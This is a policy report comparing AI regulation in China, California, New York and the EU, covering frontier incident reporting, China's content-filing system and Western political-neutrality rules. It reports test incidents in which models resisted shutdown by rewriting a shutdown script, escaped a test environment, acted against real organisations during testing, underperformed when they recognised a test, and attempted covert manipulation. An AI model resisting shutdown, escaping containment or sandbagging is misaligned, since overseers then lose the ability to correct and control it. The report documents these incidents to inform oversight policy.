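Outside testers have also found problems, and sometimes had their own incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its systems on 28 July. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Axios. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI published its findings, but neither SB 53 nor the Interim Measures required a report.

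Frontier Security, an American research firm, independently tested Kimi K3 in August with free AISI software, according to Insurance Journal (2026), though some press accounts could give the impression that AISI ran the test. Kimi K3 got out of its test environment and reached information beyond it, but it did not try to break into other companies. The Interim Measures did not require Moonshot to report this. SB 53 would be relevant only if Moonshot had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, and even then the absence of injuries would weigh against a duty to report.

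In tests for a different kind of misbehaviour, Concordia found that DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia urges caution about these figures because the model often identified the scenario as a test, so its behaviour in real use could be better or worse. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) also describes tests in which DeepSeek's latest model could still disable shutdown software, despite having stronger safety controls than earlier versions.

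Concordia's finding created no duty under China's Interim Measures. California probably would not have required a report either, since the tests were designed to provoke the behaviour and harmed nobody. A signatory to the EU's Code with a similar result would have to consider it when assessing the risk of losing control. DeepSeek has since adopted a policy of testing models without guardrails before releasing their weights.

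#### Stopping a model inside a laboratory

No official can use SB 53 or the Interim Measures to halt an internal test, and lawyers dispute whether the European Commission could do so under the AI Act. China's internet regulator and other agencies told developers in May 2026 guidelines to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic supports.

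Legal power might not be enough anyway. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American officials could stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know where the system was running, and data centres have backup power. The paper also criticises current proposals because they specify who may order a shutdown but not how anyone would carry it out. California will need to address that criticism in its proposed emergency shutdown power.

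### Gradual mass persuasion

A popular chatbot could slowly move its users toward one side of a political question without giving a false or illegal answer. If it had ten million users and changed the minds of 1% of them, that would be 100,000 people.

Researchers can detect this better by comparing chatbot users with similar non-users than by reading the chatbot's answers. They would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 51% at the usual significance level. None of the provisions discussed here requires such a study.

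China's system can detect a chatbot that departs from the government's position, but not one that moves people toward it. Its filters and question banks would probably catch a chatbot that had begun to favour Taiwanese independence, and the CAC could order the company to retrain or suspend it.

Of the Western jurisdictions compared here, only the EU has frontier rules that cover manipulation, and the Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk. But the available tests mostly measure what a model can do in a short exchange. Concordia, for example, found that V4 Pro 0813's attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's, but that result doesn't show much about the effect of a year of conversations.

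### What the rules deter

A defender of the Western laws could object that this comparison is unfair because a good law also deters misconduct. A company that expects a heavy penalty may fix a problem before a regulator hears of it.

In the simplest model, a fine deters a company if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that skipping a safety measure saves $10 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the company would come out $9 million ahead even if it were certain to be fined. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion. A 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $15 million, which is more than the company would save by skipping the measure. Lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation add to the cost of breaking the rules in both places.

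Deterrence is easiest to see in China, where a provider can lose its whole service and some companies appear to censor more than the rules require. The evidence from the West is mixed. Anthropic searched its records and disclosed its incidents though SB 53 did not require it to, but its motive could have been concern for its reputation just as easily as fear of the law.

KQED also cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. The legal risk of breaking a strict framework may have contributed, but competition explains the change at least as well.

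A fine can make detection worse if a developer has to report only what it discovers, because the developer then has a reason not to look. The EU's Code reduces this problem by not treating an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. A legislature could also penalise developers for failing to search their test records.

Deterrence helps least with downloaded weights, because an anonymous user has little reason to fear an AI regulator. It could help most with internal testing, where cutting test environments off from the internet is fairly cheap and a large fine for failing to do so might prevent more harm than a faster reporting deadline.

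### The six cases compared

These verdicts cover only the powers in each regime's AI rules and in any other laws the table mentions. They leave out deterrence and ordinary criminal law.

| Case | China | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political rumour at scale | Can detect and stop it on public services | Frontier laws do not apply | Limited detection; mainly a matter for platform law |
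| Companion chatbot harms a minor | Weak detection; can suspend the service | Frontier laws do not apply; separate companion laws do | Possible incident report; ban on exploiting a user's age |
| Weapons help from downloaded weights | No required test for weights alone; no clear power to stop release | Developer may detect it before release; state cannot stop release | Required tests before release; can restrict the model but not recall copies |
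| Autonomous cyberattack | Some monitoring of services; can suspend a public agent | No report below a high threshold; can penalise a broken framework | Report within five days; can restrict the model |
| Misbehaviour in internal testing | Interim Measures do not apply | Quarterly summaries and whistleblowers; no power to halt the test | Tests and reports under the Code; legal reach disputed |
| Gradual mass persuasion | Detects only movement away from official positions; can suspend the service | Frontier laws do not apply | Required assessment, but weak tests; can order changes |

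## Whether China's content-security system could police catastrophic risk

Chinese officials can already test a public AI service before launch and hold it back. James Zhang, Miles Kodama and four co-authors argue in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper for a June 2026 conference, that the government should use these tests to look for catastrophic risk as well as forbidden content.

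### The proposal

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China's leaders think the state should prepare for emergencies caused by AI.
2. The CAC already examines public generative AI services before they launch.
3. Companies already meet detailed numerical standards to get through that examination.
4. The state could therefore refuse to accept a filing until the company has adopted a frontier safety framework and tested its model for catastrophic risks.

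The evidence for the first premise dates mostly from 2025. In February, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases for broad monitoring and prevention. In April, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build systems for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, which the paper defines as events causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The plan also lists network data security, so an official could read "AI security incident" as a large leak. But TC260's framework names weapons and loss of control, which strengthens the inference.

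The second premise is true of public services, and the third is true but limited. However, Zhang and colleagues also treat the pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 as a sign that regulators are willing to set "capability-based" standards. Those pass marks measure how a model answers questions. They show that Chinese regulators will set numerical thresholds and make companies meet them, but they give officials no practice in measuring what a model can do.

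### How it fits China's emergency law

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, and TC260 used the same four in its 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest what each phase could involve for catastrophic risk:

| Phase | Suggested measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds and plan safeguards for each; share information about threats; open reporting channels to the government |
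| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly for dangerous capabilities; watch for suspicious requests; have computing providers look for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Suspend access to the model; fix the fault; report to the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; revise the safeguards; rehearse with simulated incidents |

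Frontier safety frameworks, which the paper calls frontier safety policies, belong mainly to the first two phases, prevention and monitoring. Suppose a developer promises to keep a model's weights private and screen biology questions if the model helps novices do much better at a hazardous laboratory task than they could with the internet alone. Writing that promise is prevention, and running a trial with novices on each new model is monitoring. If the result is bad, the developer knows which safeguards to apply before anyone has misused the model.

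The paper compares this monitoring to China's earthquake detection network. The comparison overstates what AI testing can detect, because a seismograph picks up an earthquake whether or not anyone predicted it, while a capability test finds only what its designers thought to look for. TC260's 2026 framework also describes models that deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, a problem that earthquake detection does not have.

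Two changes to the filing process would put the proposal into effect. A company would add a safety framework to the documents it already keeps on training data and monitoring. The framework would set several thresholds above the current model's abilities, with a plan for each. The company would also test for catastrophic risk alongside the existing tests for the 31 content risks. It could use the suite of catastrophic-risk tests published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. The government could let companies choose their thresholds, as California does, or set the thresholds and safeguards itself.

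China's ability to police catastrophic risk through its content-security system depends on legal authority, administrative reach, technical skill and political will. Proponents of the idea tend to conflate these, but China has much more of some than of others.

### Legal authority

The CAC needs little new authority to police catastrophic risk from public chatbots. The Interim Measures already require a security assessment, and TC260 can revise the standard behind it without going to the legislature. An August 2026 article for compliance professionals, Hogue-Spears's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, even says that the real question is how little Beijing would need to add.

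That view is too optimistic, because companies have to register only when they open a service to the public. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, calls registration "a survival condition" and lists removal from app stores, fines and suspension among the penalties for skipping it. That is true for companies that sell to the Chinese public, but not for a laboratory that keeps its model in-house or only publishes the weights. In August 2026, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, a model almost as good at hacking as the American ones. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

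Defenders of the proposal can partly answer this objection. A safety framework covers a company's conduct throughout research and development, so the CAC could refuse to accept a company's chatbot until the company had a framework for all its models, including unreleased ones. Nearly every leading Chinese developer runs a chatbot, so this would give officials some influence over almost all of them. Informal pressure may extend further. A summary of an August 2026 podcast from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, with the China specialists Matt Sheehan and Kevin Xu, describes releasing a frontier model without warning the authorities as "very bold and self-destructive behavior".

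Neither is a secure legal basis. The more the CAC uses filing to control research, the more obviously filing becomes a licensing system, which a departmental rule cannot create. The AI provision that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 would not supply the missing legal basis. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, it provides for better risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight by the state, but it gives companies no specific testing duty.

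A statute could police catastrophic risk. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a model AI law that would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment and maintain a system to manage them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that other experts were still circulating drafts in October 2026, but neither those drafts nor the model law is binding.

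### Administrative reach

The CAC's 2026 campaign against AI misuse is the best recent evidence of how many companies and users the agency can reach. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by 2 September, authorities across China had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. Even at the end of October, the CAC's lists of filed services and registered apps had only about 2,200 entries combined, so the campaign must have reached beyond companies that had already filed or registered.

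It also worked through intermediaries. App stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo vetted new apps more strictly and rechecked those already listed. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu tightened their review of their chatbots' training data and output. In Beijing, officials told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material, while officials in Shanghai pushed platforms to audit themselves. Few Western regulators could get so many companies to change their practices in a few months.

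The totals are much weaker evidence of how well the authorities find violations. The 5.61 million items removed could be 90% of 6.2 million violations or 10% of 56 million, and the CAC did not publish an estimate of what it missed. The 2025 campaign removed 960,000 items, but the sixfold rise since then could reflect a longer campaign, stricter enforcement or more AI-generated material.

For catastrophic risk, the kind of violation matters more than the number. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and harm to minors. An inspector can find all of these by looking at what a service shows its users. One group of penalised sites, for example, hosted AI agents with sexually explicit pictures or profiles. Xinhua's account mentions no case in which officials tested whether a model could plan a cyberattack or help with a pathogen, and they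 would not have learned how to run such tests by removing five million posts.

The campaign is therefore better evidence of the capacity to carry out the third phase of emergency response than the first two. If someone else established that a hosted model was dangerous, the CAC could probably have it removed quickly from app stores and Chinese servers.

China's reaction to OpenClaw is more relevant, because the problem was an AI system's actions. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned in March that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. As Zhang and colleagues recount, the central authorities restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Officials recognised a danger that had nothing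 to do with political content and acted within weeks. But they acted after the agent had become popular, and their remedy was to tell people not to use it.

### Technical skill

A content test can't replace a capability test, even with better questions. Suppose two chatbots both refuse 98% of requests about biological weapons, but one contains enough knowledge to guide a trained biologist through a difficult procedure and the other contains only what is in a school textbook. They would get the same score on the filing test, but if someone downloaded both models and removed their refusal training, only the first would be dangerous.

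Adding "anthrax" to the keyword list would not reveal what the model knows, because a keyword filter only controls what reaches the model or the user. The company already tests its model without the service's filters, but with the refusal training intact. Capability testers would have to remove that training too, and would need people who can tell whether a protocol would work or only looks plausible.

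#### The institutes that already run such tests

Some Chinese organisations have these skills, but the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China abroad, does not. It launched in Paris in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that, unlike those institutes, the association does not test models itself. Several members of its network do: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests range from whether an answer harms the national image to whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

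The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest towards a usable system. With Concordia AI, it published a framework in July 2025 that sets "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions, and "red lines", which can stop further development or release. For biology, it recommends question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons. These tests are cheap, and a company could run them automatically on every new model. Most weak models would score low and could be cleared immediately. A high score is harder to interpret, since someone can know the answers and still fail in a laboratory.

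Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that compares models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers on risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as China's first platform devoted to catastrophic risk. Because the platform does not depend on developers' own assessments, it suits a regulator. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

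The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory runs frontier tests, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. The group's vice-chairs come from CNCERT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a police research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. TC260's priorities for the year, published days later, included the safety of agents and guardrails. Zhou's role is the best answer to the charge that the content system lacks expertise, because TC260 is the committee that would have to write a capability standard.

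#### The industry ministry's benchmark

A second effort is less promising than it first looks. On 13 July 2026, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help build a national safety benchmark for AI models. The centre said existing frameworks could not meet safety governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

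The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the CAC's filing standard, which suggests that the centre started from the same list. Chen mentions no tests for weapons or loss of control. The benchmark will improve on the filing standard by including attempts to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, but this would mostly make the content test harder to pass. The benchmark's value for catastrophic risk is its shared platform, to which the ministry could later add other tests.

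#### Scarce and secret expertise

Testing AI models for weapons risks is difficult in ways that more money would not easily fix. Few people understand how to make a biological weapon, many of them work on secret programmes, and a good set of test questions is itself dangerous. If a weapons test followed the same route as the content test, sensitive questions would pass through hundreds of companies and the agencies they hire.

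The workload would also be unmanageable. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview used 28 biologists for 16 hours each, or 448 hours, not counting grading. Running such a trial for each of the roughly 64 services the CAC has recently accepted each month would take nearly 29,000 hours a month, or about 180 biologists working full time. Testing ten models a year would take 4,480 hours, slightly more than two people's annual work.

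A Chinese test of whether AI models can help people build weapons would have to be run centrally, kept confidential and limited to a few models. The government would need a rule for choosing those models, and officials could borrow the thresholds that the Ministry of Commerce has drafted for exports. The Cyberspace Administration of China could then keep its current test for ordinary chatbots and send the strongest models to a national laboratory.

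Chinese companies have published few safety results, which suggests that such a laboratory would have little to build on. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run other tests privately. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), call the science of measuring AI risks immature in China and elsewhere.

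### Political will

Chinese leaders now talk about catastrophic risk more directly than they did when the CAC wrote the Interim Measures. Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists at Stanford. TC260's September framework calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks. AI Safety in China notes that a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, proposed international emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment.

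DigiChina, however, points out that Chinese policy has long used "controllability" to mean political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology, and it doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about alignment as researchers understand it. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed the safety association largely because it wanted to take part in international discussions. A specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 said that leaders had put the subject on the agenda but had not made up their minds about it.

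Economic growth is the main goal that competes with safety for priority. The TC260 framework calls for norms on catastrophe but, in the same paragraph, names innovation as the "first priority". China's draft rules on generative AI were stricter than the final version of July 2023, which gave equal weight to development and security after the government had become more worried about the economy. If officials softened rules about political content for the sake of growth, they could do the same to rules about pathogens, where the harm is less familiar and no agency works mainly on the subject.

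The government had a chance to use its checkpoint in 2026 but did not visibly do so. In July, a contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* wrote that the authorities did not seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities, and that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 without obvious scrutiny. Moonshot and the CAC may have talked privately, but Moonshot still published the weights.

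Several writers at ChinaTalk predicted what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. They considered an ordinary open release, a staged release that began with ministries and trusted companies, and a secret model reserved for the state. One put the chance of a staged release at 65%. Another gave staged and open releases 45% each, and a third thought the secret model most likely, at 45%. These are guesses, but the writers all follow Chinese AI policy closely, so their disagreement is informative.

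They also identified two problems with incentives. Anyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the leadership probably has a stake in the AI race. The security services might also want to use a model that finds software flaws for their own operations, so a test that revealed this ability could lead the state to keep the model instead of making it safer. Western governments face a similar temptation, but it is more serious where the regulator publishes neither its tests nor its refusals, because outsiders could not tell which choice officials had made.

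The government is therefore likely to be more willing to test for some catastrophic risks than others. A cyberattack could hit Chinese banks or state companies, and the government already has agencies that deal with such attacks, so a cyber test seems the most plausible addition. Concordia AI reported in September that the CAC had also warned of loss of control and AI-related biological risks, but issuing a warning commits a regulator to much less than requiring a test that could delay a national champion's product.

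### What China could reuse

The existing machinery falls into three groups:

| Could be reused as it stands | Needs new tests | Needs new law |
|---|---|---|
| The filing register and its document checks | Hazardous knowledge, on a version of the model that does not refuse | Models used only inside a company |
| Test accounts, for checking a hosted model's safeguards | Help that people gain with weapons tasks | Weights published without a service |
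| App-store removal and suspension of services | Hacking by agents in isolated networks | Reports of incidents during internal testing |
| Providers' monitoring staff and emergency plans | Resistance to shutdown and deception of testers | Deadlines, written reasons and appeals when officials block a model |

Some of the second group exists in Chinese institutes and needs official backing more than invention. The third group would take longest.

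TC260 could add a safety framework to the list of filing documents fairly quickly. On its own, this would be a weak measure, because a company could choose thresholds it never expected to reach, and Zhang and colleagues concede that self-auditing can lead to opacity and underreporting. SB 53 has the same weakness, but unlike California's officials, the CAC could refuse a filing with an inadequate framework.

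## Political-content requirements for AI models in the West

Western governments also regulate some of the political content AI models produce, mostly through purchasing rules, consumer law and platform law rather than the frontier AI statutes. American measures require neutrality or truthfulness, while European ones mainly cover illegal content and risks to elections.

### An order about "woke" AI

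President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires agency heads to buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

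Trump's reasoning partly resembles the CAC's. He argued that AI will shape how Americans learn and consume information, so ideology built into a model can distort the information they receive. One of his examples was an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

The remedy is much milder than China's. The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, and it lets vendors satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgments. They can do this by publishing, for example, the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. In China, disclosing that a model was trained to give a subversive answer does not make the answer lawful.

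### From principles to contract clauses

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask about changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator, so a vendor might have to disclose that its model was trained to pass the CAC's filing test.

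The guidance does not require a bias test and sets no pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

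The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a standard clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI as a dogma and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their systems neutral. It let the government test a system at any time with benchmarks it did not have to disclose. The June draft removed "commercial efforts", which made the duty stricter, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*.

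Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the GSA's AI clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A contractor often sells a product built on someone else's model, and Jenner & Block pointed out that the model's developer may not know it is supporting a federal contract.

The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most of the language about neutrality. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". The legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this term could mean very different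 things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Contractors must also supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", which the clause no longer lists.

The government can suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its usual regulations and that formal rulemaking will follow.

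The Pentagon has kept closer to the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that its memo of 20 October calls compliance mandatory and supplies template language that officials can adapt to each purchase. Two large federal buyers adopted different wording within a day of each other, so a developer that sells to both may have to promise reasonable efforts to one and compliance with the full principles to the other.

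### American consumer law

State attorneys general can take action over products that no government agency buys. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about chatbots that had ranked Trump last among recent presidents. The prompt, reproduced in The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*, asked the chatbots to rank the last five presidents "specifically regarding antisemitism".

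A ranking of this kind is mostly opinion, which consumer-fraud law does not normally cover. Bailey argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as sources of undistorted fact but did not provide it. In a statement, the Missouri Attorney General claimed authority over the companies under the office's fraud and false-advertising powers because they earn millions of dollars from people in the state. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* treated the letters as government pressure on speech.

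The letters threatened a claim for deceptive business practices on thin evidence. Language models can give different answers to the same question. If each of four chatbots put Trump last 30% of the time, an official who asked each of them once would have a 76% chance of getting at least one such ranking. Changing "antisemitism" to "support for Israel" in the prompt might also produce a different order.

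The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, could take a similar approach nationwide. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The statement would explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law and would not create a new offence. But it would cover chatbots sold to the public, which the order on federal purchasing deliberately excludes.

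Much of the states' recent action on chatbots is unrelated to politics. In June 2026, several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

### Illegal content and elections in Europe

The EU has no equivalent of the American neutrality principle. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks, including those involving elections, illegal content and public debate. Officials examine the company's assessment and precautions rather than scoring each answer for political slant. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

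The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that generative AI systems rely on official electoral information where possible and warn users about errors. A platform that ignores these recommendations has to show that its own precautions work.

The Digital Services Act most clearly covers a chatbot when it operates inside a large platform, as Grok does on Elon Musk's social network X. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages there, including some that praised Hitler. That November it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection. Denying the Holocaust in public is a crime in France, and prosecutors in Paris added Grok's denial to an existing criminal investigation of X.

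The European Commission opened its own proceedings over Grok in January 2026. Condon mentions European investigations of both antisemitic content and sexualised material, but the Commission's announcement focused on sexualised images, so counting the whole case as regulation of political speech would be misleading.

Manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories to the EU's Code must assess. The AI Act also bans deliberately manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that only leaned towards one political party would probably escape the ban, because a regulator would have to prove both the technique and the harm.

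Chatbots give election regulators reason to worry even without deliberate manipulation. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of imaginary voters and asked for voting advice. The far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot put one of the two first more than 80% of the time. The authority did not fine anyone, but it warned voters against using chatbots this way and urged developers to stop them from giving voting advice.

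### Whether neutrality can be measured

Four advocacy groups that commented on GSA's March draft said ideological neutrality is neither technically definable nor measurable (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, 2026). GSA's chief information officer was more optimistic about measuring bias in general. He told a conference in September 2025 that agencies could use a government tool called USAi to compare models' biases, according to FedScoop. Researchers have found ways to measure several things that people mean by neutrality, but those measures can give conflicting results.

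The oldest way to measure a model's political views is to give it a questionnaire. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the popular Political Compass Test, which asks people how strongly they agree with each of 62 propositions. Researchers usually forced models to choose one of the permitted answers. When Röttger and colleagues let the models answer freely, or reworded the instructions, many answers changed. A score on such a test may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

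Another way to measure political slant is to ask the public. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) collected about 180,000 judgments from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats saw this slant too, though Republicans saw more of it. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the answers as more neutral.

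Respondents from both parties agreed on the direction of the perceived bias, so their judgments are good evidence of how people perceive the answers. These judgments can't establish whether an answer is true. If most people hold a mistaken belief about crime figures, they may judge an accurate answer as biased.

Developers prefer to compare how a model treats opposing requests. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay supporting a policy and one opposing it. Another AI model then judged whether the two responses showed the same depth and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All five models are now old, but the same method can be used to test newer ones.

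Anthropic has an interest in the result, though two rivals' models scored higher than its own. GPT-5's judgments matched those of Anthropic's main AI judge in 92% of the cases compared, while human raters agreed with one another in 85%. This agreement does not prove that the AI judges are neutral, because they may share the same slant.

Paired prompts also expose a conflict between the order's two principles. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would score perfectly on even-handedness but poorly on truth. If it refused to write the false essay, it would fail the pair. Someone has to decide which disputes deserve balance and which have a correct answer, because this can't be determined from the scores.

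The advocacy groups were therefore wrong to rule out measurement altogether. A buyer could reasonably reject a model that helps campaigners for one party but refuses the same help to the other. But a clause against "unsolicited ideological content" must be defined before a benchmark can be used to enforce it, and GSA's clause does not set a passing score for contractors.

### Four differences from Chinese content rules

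The American and Chinese governments both care about the political content of AI output, which gives some basis for comparing the American order to Chinese censorship. The comparison is less convincing on what a company stands to lose, which views the state requires, whether a court can intervene and whom the authorities punish.

| | China | US federal purchasing | Missouri letters | EU and member states |
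|---|---|---|---|---|
| At stake | Access to the public market | Sales to agencies | A consumer-fraud claim | Fines and, in serious cases, limits on a service |
| Required view | Core socialist values | Neutrality; the order names DEI as a dogma | "Objective" facts, in the attorney general's view | No general doctrine, but some countries ban particular claims |
| Court review | Weak in practice | Contract and constitutional claims | State or federal courts | National and EU courts |
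| Who faces penalties | Providers, and users who spread banned content | Contractors | Developers | Companies, and users who publish illegal content |

The first difference matters most to a company. A developer that fails the CAC's test cannot lawfully open its chatbot to the Chinese public, whereas one that refuses GSA's terms loses federal customers but can sell the same chatbot to everyone else in America. Missouri's letters are closer to the Chinese rules on this point because they concerned products for the general public, but threatening to sue is a much weaker power than withholding permission.

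The contrast between doctrine and neutrality is less clear. The order calls for neutrality but singles out one set of ideas as dogma, which the four advocacy groups consider a contradiction. Vought's guidance omits the reference to DEI when quoting the neutrality principle, and GSA's final clause also leaves it out, but neither document changes the order. France goes further than the United States in one narrow area by punishing denial of a specific historical fact. China's list of protected subjects is far broader and includes the political system.

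American courts can do more to restrain officials than Chinese courts do in practice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a state may not alter a private platform's choice of content simply to achieve a better ideological balance. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's consumer-law investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Missouri would face both precedents if it sued over a presidential ranking. It could reply that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept a chatbot company's argument that it is.

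Court rulings are less predictable when the government acts as a buyer. A contractor can challenge the termination of its contract, but the order expressly creates no new right to sue. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, a federal court in California found that one government measure was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. A federal appeals court upheld a parallel measure in September 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic lost months of government business despite judicial review.

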